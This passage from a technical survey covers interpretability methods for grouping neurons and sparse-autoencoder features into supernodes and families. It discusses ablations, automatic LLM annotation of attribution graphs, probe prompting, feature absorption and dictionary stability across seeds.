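Removing a group can have a large effect on the logits without changing the top answer. The difference between the logits of two answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With 42 at 92.2% and 18 at 7.6%, the difference is ln(92.2/7.6), or about 2.5. The even answer 40 normally has a probability below 0.05%, so it trails 42 by more than 7.5. When the team removed "correct even sums", the gap between 42 and 40 shrank to ln(74.2/7.8), or about 2.3. That group therefore accounted for more than 5 points of 42's lead over 40, and 42 remained the top answer only because its lead was so large to begin with.

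Redundancy, as in the voting example, could explain where such a lead comes from. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies the base version of the same model, before it was trained to follow instructions. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of the layer, that write to the part of the residual stream where the sum appears. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. So even if the model's addition is redundant, removing the right neurons together can still break it.

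Feucht and colleagues sorted the 28 neurons by how often their activity repeats as the sum increases, for example every 2, 5 or 10. Two of them track whether the sum is even or odd. Removing only this pair "blurred" the model's predictions, shifting probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity. This closely resembles the effect of ADAG's "correct even operand sums" group on 41 and 43. Goodfire, the company behind the work, suggests a reason for the blur in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Neurons that track the overall size of a number are imprecise, and a parity signal helps separate 17 from 16 and 18. Such a group would normally change how strongly the model favors the right answer without changing which answer comes first.

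A second possibility is that 256 groups are too many. If ADAG split one rule across several groups, removing any one of them would leave the rest of the rule working. That would also explain the two groups for even sums and the repeated labels. But the labels are weak evidence, because the team reduced two long descriptions to three words at most, so very different groups may have ended up with the same label.

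The grouping could also be poor. The low silhouette scores are little evidence of this because they were for smaller numbers of groups, but the labels that predict the wrong change suggest it may be. A group that mixes neurons for several rules would have a weak effect on each of them. ADAG can also separate neurons that belong to one step of a computation if they respond to different operands. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period can be active on different inputs and give the right result only when added together. Grouping by period puts such neurons in one group, whereas ADAG's profiles could easily split them into several.

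Researchers could test these explanations against each other by removing several groups at once and measuring the change in logits rather than the top answer. The two groups for even sums would be a good place to start. If they are parts of one rule, removing both should raise the logits of the odd neighbors of 42 far more than removing either one. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects would be evidence of redundancy, with each group compensating for the loss of the other.

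To test for excessive splitting, the team could cluster the same neurons into 128, 64 and 32 groups. Merging the pieces of a rule should produce a group with a strong effect that fits its label. Merging unrelated groups would also produce a stronger effect, but on a wider mix of wrong answers. To test for poor grouping, the team could shuffle neurons between groups while keeping the group sizes the same. If the shuffled groups change the answers in equally specific ways, the clustering has added nothing. It would also help to check how ADAG distributes the 28 neurons from layer 18, if they have the same role in the Instruct version.

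Removing all 57 groups together would test the circuit as a whole. Arora and colleagues already do this with their neuron circuits. They ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact, and apply the faithfulness formula. They call the result completeness, though it differs from the completeness score of Ameisen and colleagues. The ideal value is 0, which means that none of the behavior remains without the circuit. If Llama still answered 42 with all 57 groups removed, the redundancy would lie outside the traced neurons, and regrouping them could not reveal it. Any of these tests would need more than one sum, since 18 + 24 may be unusually easy for the model.

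## Grouping features by written descriptions and by test prompts

ADAG forms its groups first and labels them afterwards. Two other methods first establish what each feature responds to, then group features with similar meanings. One uses written descriptions of the features, and the other uses a handful of test prompts. Both have been tested on Gemma-2-2B.

### Three passes over a list of descriptions

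Sorting the features in one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried perhaps the simplest way to automate this work, which was to give OpenAI's GPT-5 mini the feature descriptions and have it sort the features.

GPT-5 mini first describes each transcoder feature, using five passages that strongly activate it and the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. For example, it described one feature as "say capital city" because that feature is active on words such as "in" and "from" just before the name of a capital or another place. The grouping then takes three passes.

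1. GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence on the output, forms groups and names them.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It adds each one to an existing group, leaves it ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

In every pass, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. Its instructions are to keep features for a concept ("Texas") apart from features that promote the word ("say Texas"), to leave out features for grammar and punctuation, and to use names of at most five words. It does not receive a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to process, and one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

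### Two detection scores

To score a group, Patel and colleagues have a language model condense the members' descriptions into a single description of the group. A language model then uses this description in two tests:

- **Feature detection:** pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.
- **Text detection:** pick the five passages out of ten that activate a feature in the group. Guessing would get 50% right.

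The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph. The team compared its method with 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library, on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "3 + 5 =".

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
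| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 11.6 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are as interpretable as the human ones. The nearly equal text detection scores support this. The human groups scored slightly higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge (81.9% to 81.3%) and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge (72.0% to 70.9%).

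The automatic method's large lead in feature detection overstates its advantage over people. The method groups features by their descriptions, and the test uses the same descriptions, whereas people may also have considered a feature's edges. The wrong options are probably also easier for the automatic groups. Once GPT-5 mini has sorted a whole graph, the ungrouped features are those it considered irrelevant, such as features for punctuation, and these are easy to rule out. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so the features they left ungrouped must include many that would fit one of their groups. This would explain why the automatic score stays close to 82% when the model sorts the top 50 to 200 features and rises to 93% only when it sorts all of them.

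### The missing state in questions about capitals

The team also wrote 100 prompts with a known intermediate step, such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". Half involve a US state and half involve another country. In 97 of the 100 graphs, the method produced a group for the right state or country. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini missed a relevant feature, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

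The instructions probably helped, because they tell the model to keep intermediate reasoning steps in group names and to lean towards keeping groups for neighboring states. The 97% was therefore measured on a kind of question the researchers had in mind when they wrote the instructions.

The steering check gives some evidence that the groups affect the model's answers. Setting the features for the state or country to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling their activation raised it. This held for prompts Gemma had answered correctly and for those it had answered wrongly. The increase is more informative than the decrease, because almost any damage to a network can lower an answer's probability.

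When grouping takes little effort, researchers can also search for graphs worth studying. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate the graphs for signs of unexpected computation, reviewed ten by hand, and found two interesting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text does not mention water. Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", which the team takes as a sign of planning. But many rivers are called North Fork, so the features may simply help to predict "Fork".

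### Coherent groups that miss how the model adds

The method showed a serious weakness when Patel and colleagues applied it to about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers. Many of the resulting groups concerned tokens in the prompt, with names such as "digit 1/4" and "plus sign". Others had vague names, such as "digits and currency" or "year digits". A language model then classified all 1,885 group names.

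| What the name refers to | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| A mechanism of arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

On 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on feature detection, compared with 10% for guessing. Text detection fell to 70%, which was also well above chance. The groups were coherent, but almost none of their names gave any information about how the model adds.

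For example, suppose one feature responds to 6 + 9, another to 7 + 8 and a third to sums near 92. In ordinary text, all three respond mostly to dates, page numbers and prices, so GPT-5 mini describes each as "digits in dates and tables" and puts them in a group called "numbers". If the nine wrong options are features for punctuation and place names, any competent judge will find the right one. The group then gets a perfect score even though it combines features from the two separate paths that Lindsey and colleagues found for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

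Information about what a feature computes can be lost when its description is written, before any grouping. The 6 + 9 feature in Claude was active in journal citations and astronomical tables, where the addition is implicit, so a description based on a few passages would rarely include the rule. Features involved in recalling capitals are easier to describe because each step of the computation is a concept with a name. For example, a feature for Texas is active on the word "Texas" and is described that way.

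The detection scores also don't depend on the edges of the graph. Randomly rewiring the pruned graph would leave the groups and their scores unchanged. But a mechanism consists largely of connections. According to the two-path account, rough size and last digit reach the answer by different routes, and testing whether a group's members are similar can't confirm or refute that.

Gemma-2-2B, however, may not add the same way Claude does. Gemma writes its answer one digit at a time, so the graph for "114 + 405 =" explains only the "5" that begins 519. The absence of a group for last digits therefore does not prove that the method missed one. Still, the model needs some information about the size of the sum to choose the 5, and no group in that graph is labeled as carrying it.

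Patel and colleagues think better descriptions might solve the problem without a change to the general approach. The obvious way to improve the descriptions is to base them on a feature's activity across many sums, as in operand plots. ADAG, which uses activity and attributions on the sums themselves, did find groups such as "sums near 42".

### Neurons and transcoder features on the same prompts

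The method needs only descriptions, so researchers can also apply it to neurons. Patel and colleagues used ADAG's code to build neuron graphs for the same 100 capitals prompts, then described and grouped the neurons as before. A neuron's activation can be negative, unlike a transcoder feature's, so they wrote separate descriptions for positive and negative activity.

| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
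|---|---|---|
| Total | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| In a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

The neuron graphs also lacked some groups that the transcoder graphs had. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the neuron graph had no "Vermont" group. For the prompt about Wilmington, Delaware, it had no "Philadelphia" or "New Jersey" group.

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons do not correspond to a clean concept. But part of the difference comes from the larger number of neurons. They kept 150 neurons per graph so that a similar number would end up in groups, and less influential components are harder to assign to a group. On the 15 human-annotated graphs, 54% of the top 50 transcoder features were in a group, compared with 45% of the top 150. This drop is much smaller than the one from 60% to 22%, so the choice of units probably matters as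 well.

An ungrouped neuron may still be important, since pruning had already removed the least influential ones. A summary made from neurons may leave out many influential ones because no short description fits them.

### Probe prompts and four feature roles

Passages from a large body of text show where a feature is most active, but they differ in many ways at once. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) instead tests features on four or five short prompts. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes these prompts in a similar style. For the Dallas question, they include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

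One feature in layer 20 shows why the probes help. In the original prompt, it is active only on the word "is", so it could be a detector for that word. In the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and its highest activation comes just before "capital". It seems to prepare the model to say "capital".

The method measures where each feature peaks in each probe, how widely its activity spreads and how consistent the pattern is. It then uses fixed cutoffs to assign each feature to one of four roles.

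| Role | Behavior across the probes | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word | Texas |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Hopper |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text, without a clear peak | (capital) related |
| Say X | Peaks on words such as "is" or "the" near a content word, in later layers | Say (Austin) |

Dictionary and concept features take their names from the content word that activates them most. For a "say X" feature, the method looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forward from "is" or "the" and backward from "of". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

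Unlike GPT-5 mini's choices, every assignment follows from a rule that a researcher can inspect and change. The exact cutoffs matter little, because moving any of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The number of roles is more arbitrary. Birardi and Paulo applied several standard clustering methods to the same measurements, and the number of clusters favored ranged from 8 to 13.

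On the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting diagram had a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a diagram made by a person. The difference is weak evidence about the quality of the groups, because the human diagram contained only about 20 features and omitted features lower the score. An earlier version of the paper compared three ways of grouping the same 39 features, and all three had nearly the same completeness.

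### Swapping one concept for another

A better test is to use the groups to change the model's answer. For a prompt about Colorado Springs, where the expected answer is "Denver", Birardi and Paulo suppress the features grouped under Colorado and Denver. They also amplify the features grouped under Michigan and Lansing in the graph for a prompt about Detroit. They count the swap as successful if "Lansing" appears in roughly the next ten tokens, which it did here.

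Each swap can involve three concepts: the one in the prompt (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). The researchers tried all seven combinations. If a swap failed at the standard strength, they tried up to 12 other strengths. The table gives two hit rates, one for the best combination and strength on each pair, and one for the single combination that worked best overall at the standard strength. As a control, they used the same number of random features from the same layers and kept the best result from three random sets.

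| Task | Pairs | Best for each pair | Best fixed combination | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

The 0.7% for states is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 4.6% for single random sets at standard strength, because the best of several attempts cannot do worse than the average attempt. But both figures are far below the hit rate for the labeled groups.

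Random features removed the original answer nearly as often as the labeled groups in the state task (83% of cases, compared with 93%), and more often on books. Removing "Denver" is therefore poor evidence for a label, much weaker than producing "Lansing", which requires the amplified features to carry that particular answer.

Groups for the answer can produce it directly, so swapping only the intermediate concept is a stricter test of the two-step account. These swaps succeeded in 24.1% of cases for states and 63.3% for books. Also swapping the groups for the concept in the prompt usually lowered the success rate. For books, swapping the book and the author worked 66.7% of the time, but adding the character reduced this to 5.6%. The character labels may still describe the features correctly, but these swaps provide little evidence that the features influence the answer in the expected way.

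The automatic groups did about as well as human ones in a smaller test. The only graph with human labels was the one for Dallas, so Birardi and Paulo tried to turn the answers for the other 49 states into "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups and for 38 with the human groups. They amplified an average of almost 97 features per attempt with the automatic groups and four with the human groups.

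### A baseline with the same total influence

Labeled groups might work simply because they contain influential features. To check this, Birardi and Paulo built a baseline that ignores labels. For each swap, they added up the influence B of the labeled features they had used. They then ranked all features in the graph by influence and took the smallest number K for which

I₁ + I₂ + … + I_K ≥ B

where I₁ is the influence of the top feature, I₂ that of the second, and so on. They did this separately for the suppressed and the amplified features. Suppose that 40 labeled features have an influence of 0.001 each, or 0.04 in total. If the top three features have influences of 0.02, 0.015 and 0.01, those three already reach the target. The baseline thus matches the total influence but usually contains far fewer features.

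It produced hits for 4.2% of state pairs, 4.4% of book pairs, 1.1% of product pairs and 7.1% of painting pairs. The labeled groups produced hits for 16.1% of painting pairs, but there were only 56 of these pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

This comparison is also uneven, because the labeled method could choose the best of seven combinations and the baseline had only one set of features. It is fairer to compare the baseline with fixed combinations. Their hit rates are still far above the baseline's for states, books and products, even though the baseline could also try different strengths. For paintings, they do no better than the baseline (6.7% against 7.1%).

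An earlier run of the Dallas experiment shows how much the choice of combination matters. Birardi and Paulo took the 21, 100 or 200 most influential Dallas features, used the automatic labels to divide them into concepts, and tried all seven combinations. With 21, 100 and 200 features, at least one combination worked for 63%, 69% and 82% of the other states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% when they used the same features as a single set. They dismissed the earlier run as an unfair control because it used the labels, but it shows that the labels make it possible to leave out features that get in the way.

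### Changes since the first version

The paper's first version, from November 2025, had no interventions. It examined five prompts and relied on graph scores and on signs of coherence, such as whether the features in a group peaked on the same words. It also reported that 25 of 39 features from the Dallas graph carried over to a prompt about Oakland. The latest version, from June 2026, adds the swaps and both baselines. It compares many more pairs of prompts and finds that Dallas and Oakland were an unusually favorable choice, with more overlap than about 93% of pairs of states.

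The new comparison of the Dallas and Oakland graphs suggests that some group names are too specific. Of the 148 features found in both graphs, 119 were in the same group in both. Another 15 were called "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other, and four changed from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo consider these changes appropriate because the names fit the new prompt. But a feature writes the same vectors in both graphs, so one named after both capitals probably promotes capitals in general. Austin is the only capital mentioned in the Dallas probes, so the rules cannot distinguish a feature for Austin from a feature for any capital. Testing the same feature on probes about several states would show which it is.

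## Clustering dictionary features into families

The supernodes and clusters described so far group the parts that were active on a particular prompt or task. Researchers can also sort a whole dictionary into families of related features without a task in mind. A family often has a general "parent", such as a feature for mathematics, and several specific "children", such as features for algebra and geometry. Families are common because of how sparse autoencoders learn.

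### Feature splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a feature from the smaller one often splits into several narrower features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies this splitting in features that recognize a token's first letter. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, one feature responds to tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with uppercase "L".

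To detect such splits, the team trained a simple classifier for each letter on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second feature helped noticeably for L but made almost no difference for N. Splitting does little harm to interpretation, since anyone who finds both features can use them together.

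Absorption is harder to notice. Feature 6510 in layer 3 appears to recognize tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of various words and ablated the features on each word. For "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S.

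The vector of feature 1085 has a component in the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510. But feature 1085 is active about five times as strongly, so the two contribute similar amounts in that direction. After the team removed this component from feature 1085's vector, ablating the feature had little effect. Feature 1085, the more specific feature, had absorbed the information that its general parent should have carried.

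The training objective explains why this happens. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S", w is the direction for the rest of the word's meaning, and both have length 1 and are at right angles. The autoencoder can copy this vector perfectly in two ways:

| Solution | Active features on "short" | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | "Starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 |
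| Absorbed | "Short" at √2, with the vector (s + w)/√2 | 1.41 |

The error is zero in both cases, but the absorbed solution lowers the sparsity penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ and changes nothing on other words that start with S. Training therefore favors a parent feature that doesn't fire on some of the words it should cover.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features were active independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could be active only together with another (the parent), the autoencoder learned a version of the parent that switched off whenever the child was active.

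The team found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind published for Gemma. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. They counted a case only if the parent feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated, so they probably underestimated how often absorption occurs.

### Families from features that are active together

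O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped features by how often they are active on the same texts. They worked with embeddings, which are vectors that summarize whole texts for search, rather than with a chatbot's internal activations. Their data came from the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. They first selected features whose written descriptions predicted their activity well, and then took these steps:

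1. For each pair of features i and j, count the abstracts on which both are active, and divide by the number on which i is active.
2. Drop all links with a value below 0.1.
3. Keep the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop (a maximum spanning tree).
4. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one.
5. Start at each feature with no incoming link and follow the arrows. All the features along the way form a family.
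6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, to find smaller families within the larger ones. Discard near-duplicates.

Suppose a feature for galaxies is active on 1,000 abstracts and one for dwarf galaxies is active on 100, and both are active on 90. The galaxy feature is active on 90% of the abstracts where the dwarf galaxy feature is active, but the dwarf galaxy feature is active on 9% of the abstracts where the galaxy feature is active. The arrow runs from galaxies to dwarf galaxies because the galaxy feature is more common.

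In a true hierarchy, children should often be active with their parent but rarely with one another. The fourth column of the table compares these two frequencies. The last column gives the share of features that belong to a "clean" family, meaning one whose overall description predicts its activity well.

| Field | Dictionary size | Features per family | Parent–child relative to child–child | In a clean family |
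|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 6 | 11.0 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 6 | 11.8 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 7 | 6.9 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 5 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 7 | 1.2 | 41% |

The astrophysics families fit the expected pattern well. The pattern is much weaker in machine learning, and it almost disappears in the largest dictionary. Even the high values are partly a product of the method, which links features that are active together and always makes the more common one the parent. A common feature overlaps with others more often than a rare one, regardless of what the features mean.

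Absorption can also cause clustering based on joint activity to miss related features. "Starts with S" and "short" are closely related but never active on the same token, so this method would leave them unconnected or connect them only through a third feature.

### Similar directions and the weekday circle

Another way to find related features is to compare the vectors they write. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) linked features whose vectors had a cosine similarity above some threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, the method behind ADAG. Linking by threshold can put two quite different features in the same cluster if a chain of similar ones connects them.

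The team was looking for concepts that need more than one dimension. If a model arranges the seven weekdays in a circle, it takes two coordinates to specify a day. An autoencoder could cover the circle with two features, but both would usually have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty is lower if the autoencoder instead learns many features that each cover a small part of the circle. The vectors of these features lie close together, so clustering should put them in one group.

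For each cluster, Engels and colleagues reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's features. They then scored whether the result was a single unit, meaning that it did not separate into independent quantities, like latitude and longitude, or into alternatives that never occur together, like dog breeds.

Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the 20th century 15th, and the one for months 28th. Combining the scores differently moved months to 105th. The team had already noticed these three clusters by eye. They found few other interpretable clusters of this kind, and were unsure whether such clusters were rare or the method had missed them.

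In these cases, the group contains information that its members lack. For example, the Tuesday feature's position on the circle shows that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, which the feature alone does not show.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The team moved the activation on "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation.

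They had fitted this circle directly to the model's activations. The plane from the autoencoder cluster was nearly as good. In layer 8 of Mistral, it left the original answer's logit an average of 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When they reused both in layer 6, the cluster's plane still worked, with a gap of 2.32, while the circle fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the cluster captures something Mistral uses.

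A circle does not prove that a model calculates with it, though. GPT-2 has one too, but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as it would by guessing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites the finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle for the computation.

Gupta and colleagues examined whether the weekday circle is a continuous scale, on which a point between Monday and Tuesday also has a meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbors. But in Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

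Gupta and colleagues also found that the position between days had no visible effect on the hour the model predicted for prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbor changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When the team moved steadily around the circle in layer 2, later activations changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between.

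They conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states, although they caution that a concept with only seven values may be a special case. A list of seven features may therefore not lose much information about weekdays. Clustering the features also shows the order of the days, but it probably doesn't recover a continuous variable that had been split among them.

### A dictionary of feature vectors

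Similarity clusters usually place each feature in a single family, but a feature can have several relatives that have little to do with each other. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, so that a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favors the combined features even if the network handles color and shape separately.

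The team compared dictionaries of different sizes by "stitching" them together, adding features from the larger to the smaller. If the reconstruction of the activations improved, the new feature contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the stitched dictionary represented the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so for GPT-2 the team classified a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

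By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 had at least one close relative in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked these relatives into families spanning both dictionaries, then replaced the old members of each family with the new ones. On average, this improved the copy and reduced the number of active features. Some of the larger dictionary's features had several relatives in the smaller one, as "blue square" would.

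The team then trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", to reconstruct the feature vectors of another autoencoder. It represented 49,152 GPT-2 features with a dictionary of 2,304 entries, using about four entries per feature. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. All features that share an entry can be read as a family, so the Einstein feature belongs to several families.

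The entry for the letter E also suggests a way to find absorbed parents. The Einstein feature seems to carry information about its first letter, as "short" does in Gemma. Chanin and colleagues hoped extensions of this technique might reduce absorption.

The entries account for only 55% of the variation in the feature vectors, so these families leave out much of what distinguishes the features. The entries' descriptions are informative but imprecise. Given the descriptions of a feature's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

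A comparison with smaller dictionaries is more persuasive. Many entries closely resembled features that an ordinary autoencoder of similar size had learned from the model's activations. Replacing the entries with those features, and retraining the part that selects them, reduced accuracy only slightly. Two different procedures had therefore produced similar general concepts.

### Nested dictionaries

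The methods above look for families after training. *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, build a hierarchy into the dictionary from the start. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, the designer chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. Training then minimizes the total error

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the copy of x made with only the first mᵢ features. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch of training data.

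With sizes of 1,000 and 16,000, for instance, the first 1,000 features must produce a reasonable copy on their own. They can do this best by covering broad concepts, which leaves narrower ones to the other 15,000. This should also discourage absorption. If the first 1,000 include a "starts with S" feature but not a "short" feature, they can represent the first letter of "short" only if the "starts with S" feature is active on that word.

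*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the design achieves the best or nearly the best results on several tests, including finding a concept with few features and removing a chosen concept. It also warns that nesting does not guarantee the same features in every training run. The order separates general from specific features but does not show which ones are related, so researchers still need another method to connect "short" to "starts with S" rather than to some other broad feature.

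### The same model with another random seed

The random seed determines an autoencoder's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries trained identically except for the seed. For one MLP block in Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

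This does not necessarily rule out families, because two dictionaries could represent the same group of concepts with different individual features. To test a version of this idea, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They then checked how often each feature had a counterpart in the other runs, defined as a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

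On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the runs. This is much higher than the 30% for Llama, but the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule were all different. The team called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
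|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the λ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, makes the most accurate copies but has the most unstable features. Paulo and Belrose had also found it less stable than the standard type. Longer training helps only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

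Gerasimov and colleagues then looked at the unstable features as a group. Their vectors covered fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and their main directions in one run also approximated the unstable features in other runs well. The unstable features therefore occupied much the same subspace across runs, even though the individual features changed with the seed.

The team showed how this can happen using artificial data built from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had arbitrary directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds almost always recovered the first 80. They also found the correct plane but divided it differently, so features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

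This supports looking at groups but is weak evidence for particular families. In GPT-2, the region shared by the unstable features has an effective size of about 60% of all dimensions, or hundreds of directions. Two dictionaries could share a region that large and still produce different six-feature families. A more direct test would be to build families separately from two runs and check whether the families respond to the same texts and cover the same small set of directions.

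The unstable features also matter less to the model. Their descriptions often concern surface details such as fragments of words. Because unstable features are less active, the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but removing them still did much less damage. The team removed them in groups, so overlap between a few similar features is unlikely to explain the small effect.

A coherent label for a family of features is poor evidence that another run would produce the same family. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the features reappeared reliably, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

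### Whether a family does more than its members

If families are real units, using their members together should have some advantage over using single features. It does for recognizing the first letters of words. The features for lowercase and uppercase "L" together identify words that start with L much better than either does alone.

The evidence is less favorable for the families of O'Neill and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote one description per family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate its features. The predictions typically correlated with the actual activity at 0.70 to 0.76 in astrophysics and 0.59 to 0.71 in machine learning, compared with 0.85 to 0.98 and 0.65 to 0.71 for single features. The tests used somewhat different samples, but the families did no better than single features even though the team had built them only from features that already had good descriptions.

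O'Neill and colleagues also compared families with single features as ways to steer a search engine. They weakened one topic in a query and strengthened another, then had a language model look at the search results and pick the changed topics from five options. At the same similarity to the original query, accuracy was about 20% higher with single features than when a language model was asked to rewrite the query. Changing whole families was about as accurate as changing single features, but it did better than rewriting only when the aim was to weaken a topic.

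The team's explanation for this difference is plausible. Removing a topic requires suppressing all the features that carry it, whereas a general feature may be enough to add it. Absorption strengthens the first point. Ablating feature 6510 to remove information about the letter S from Gemma would leave that information intact for "short". The family is therefore a better unit for removing a concept than its most obvious member.

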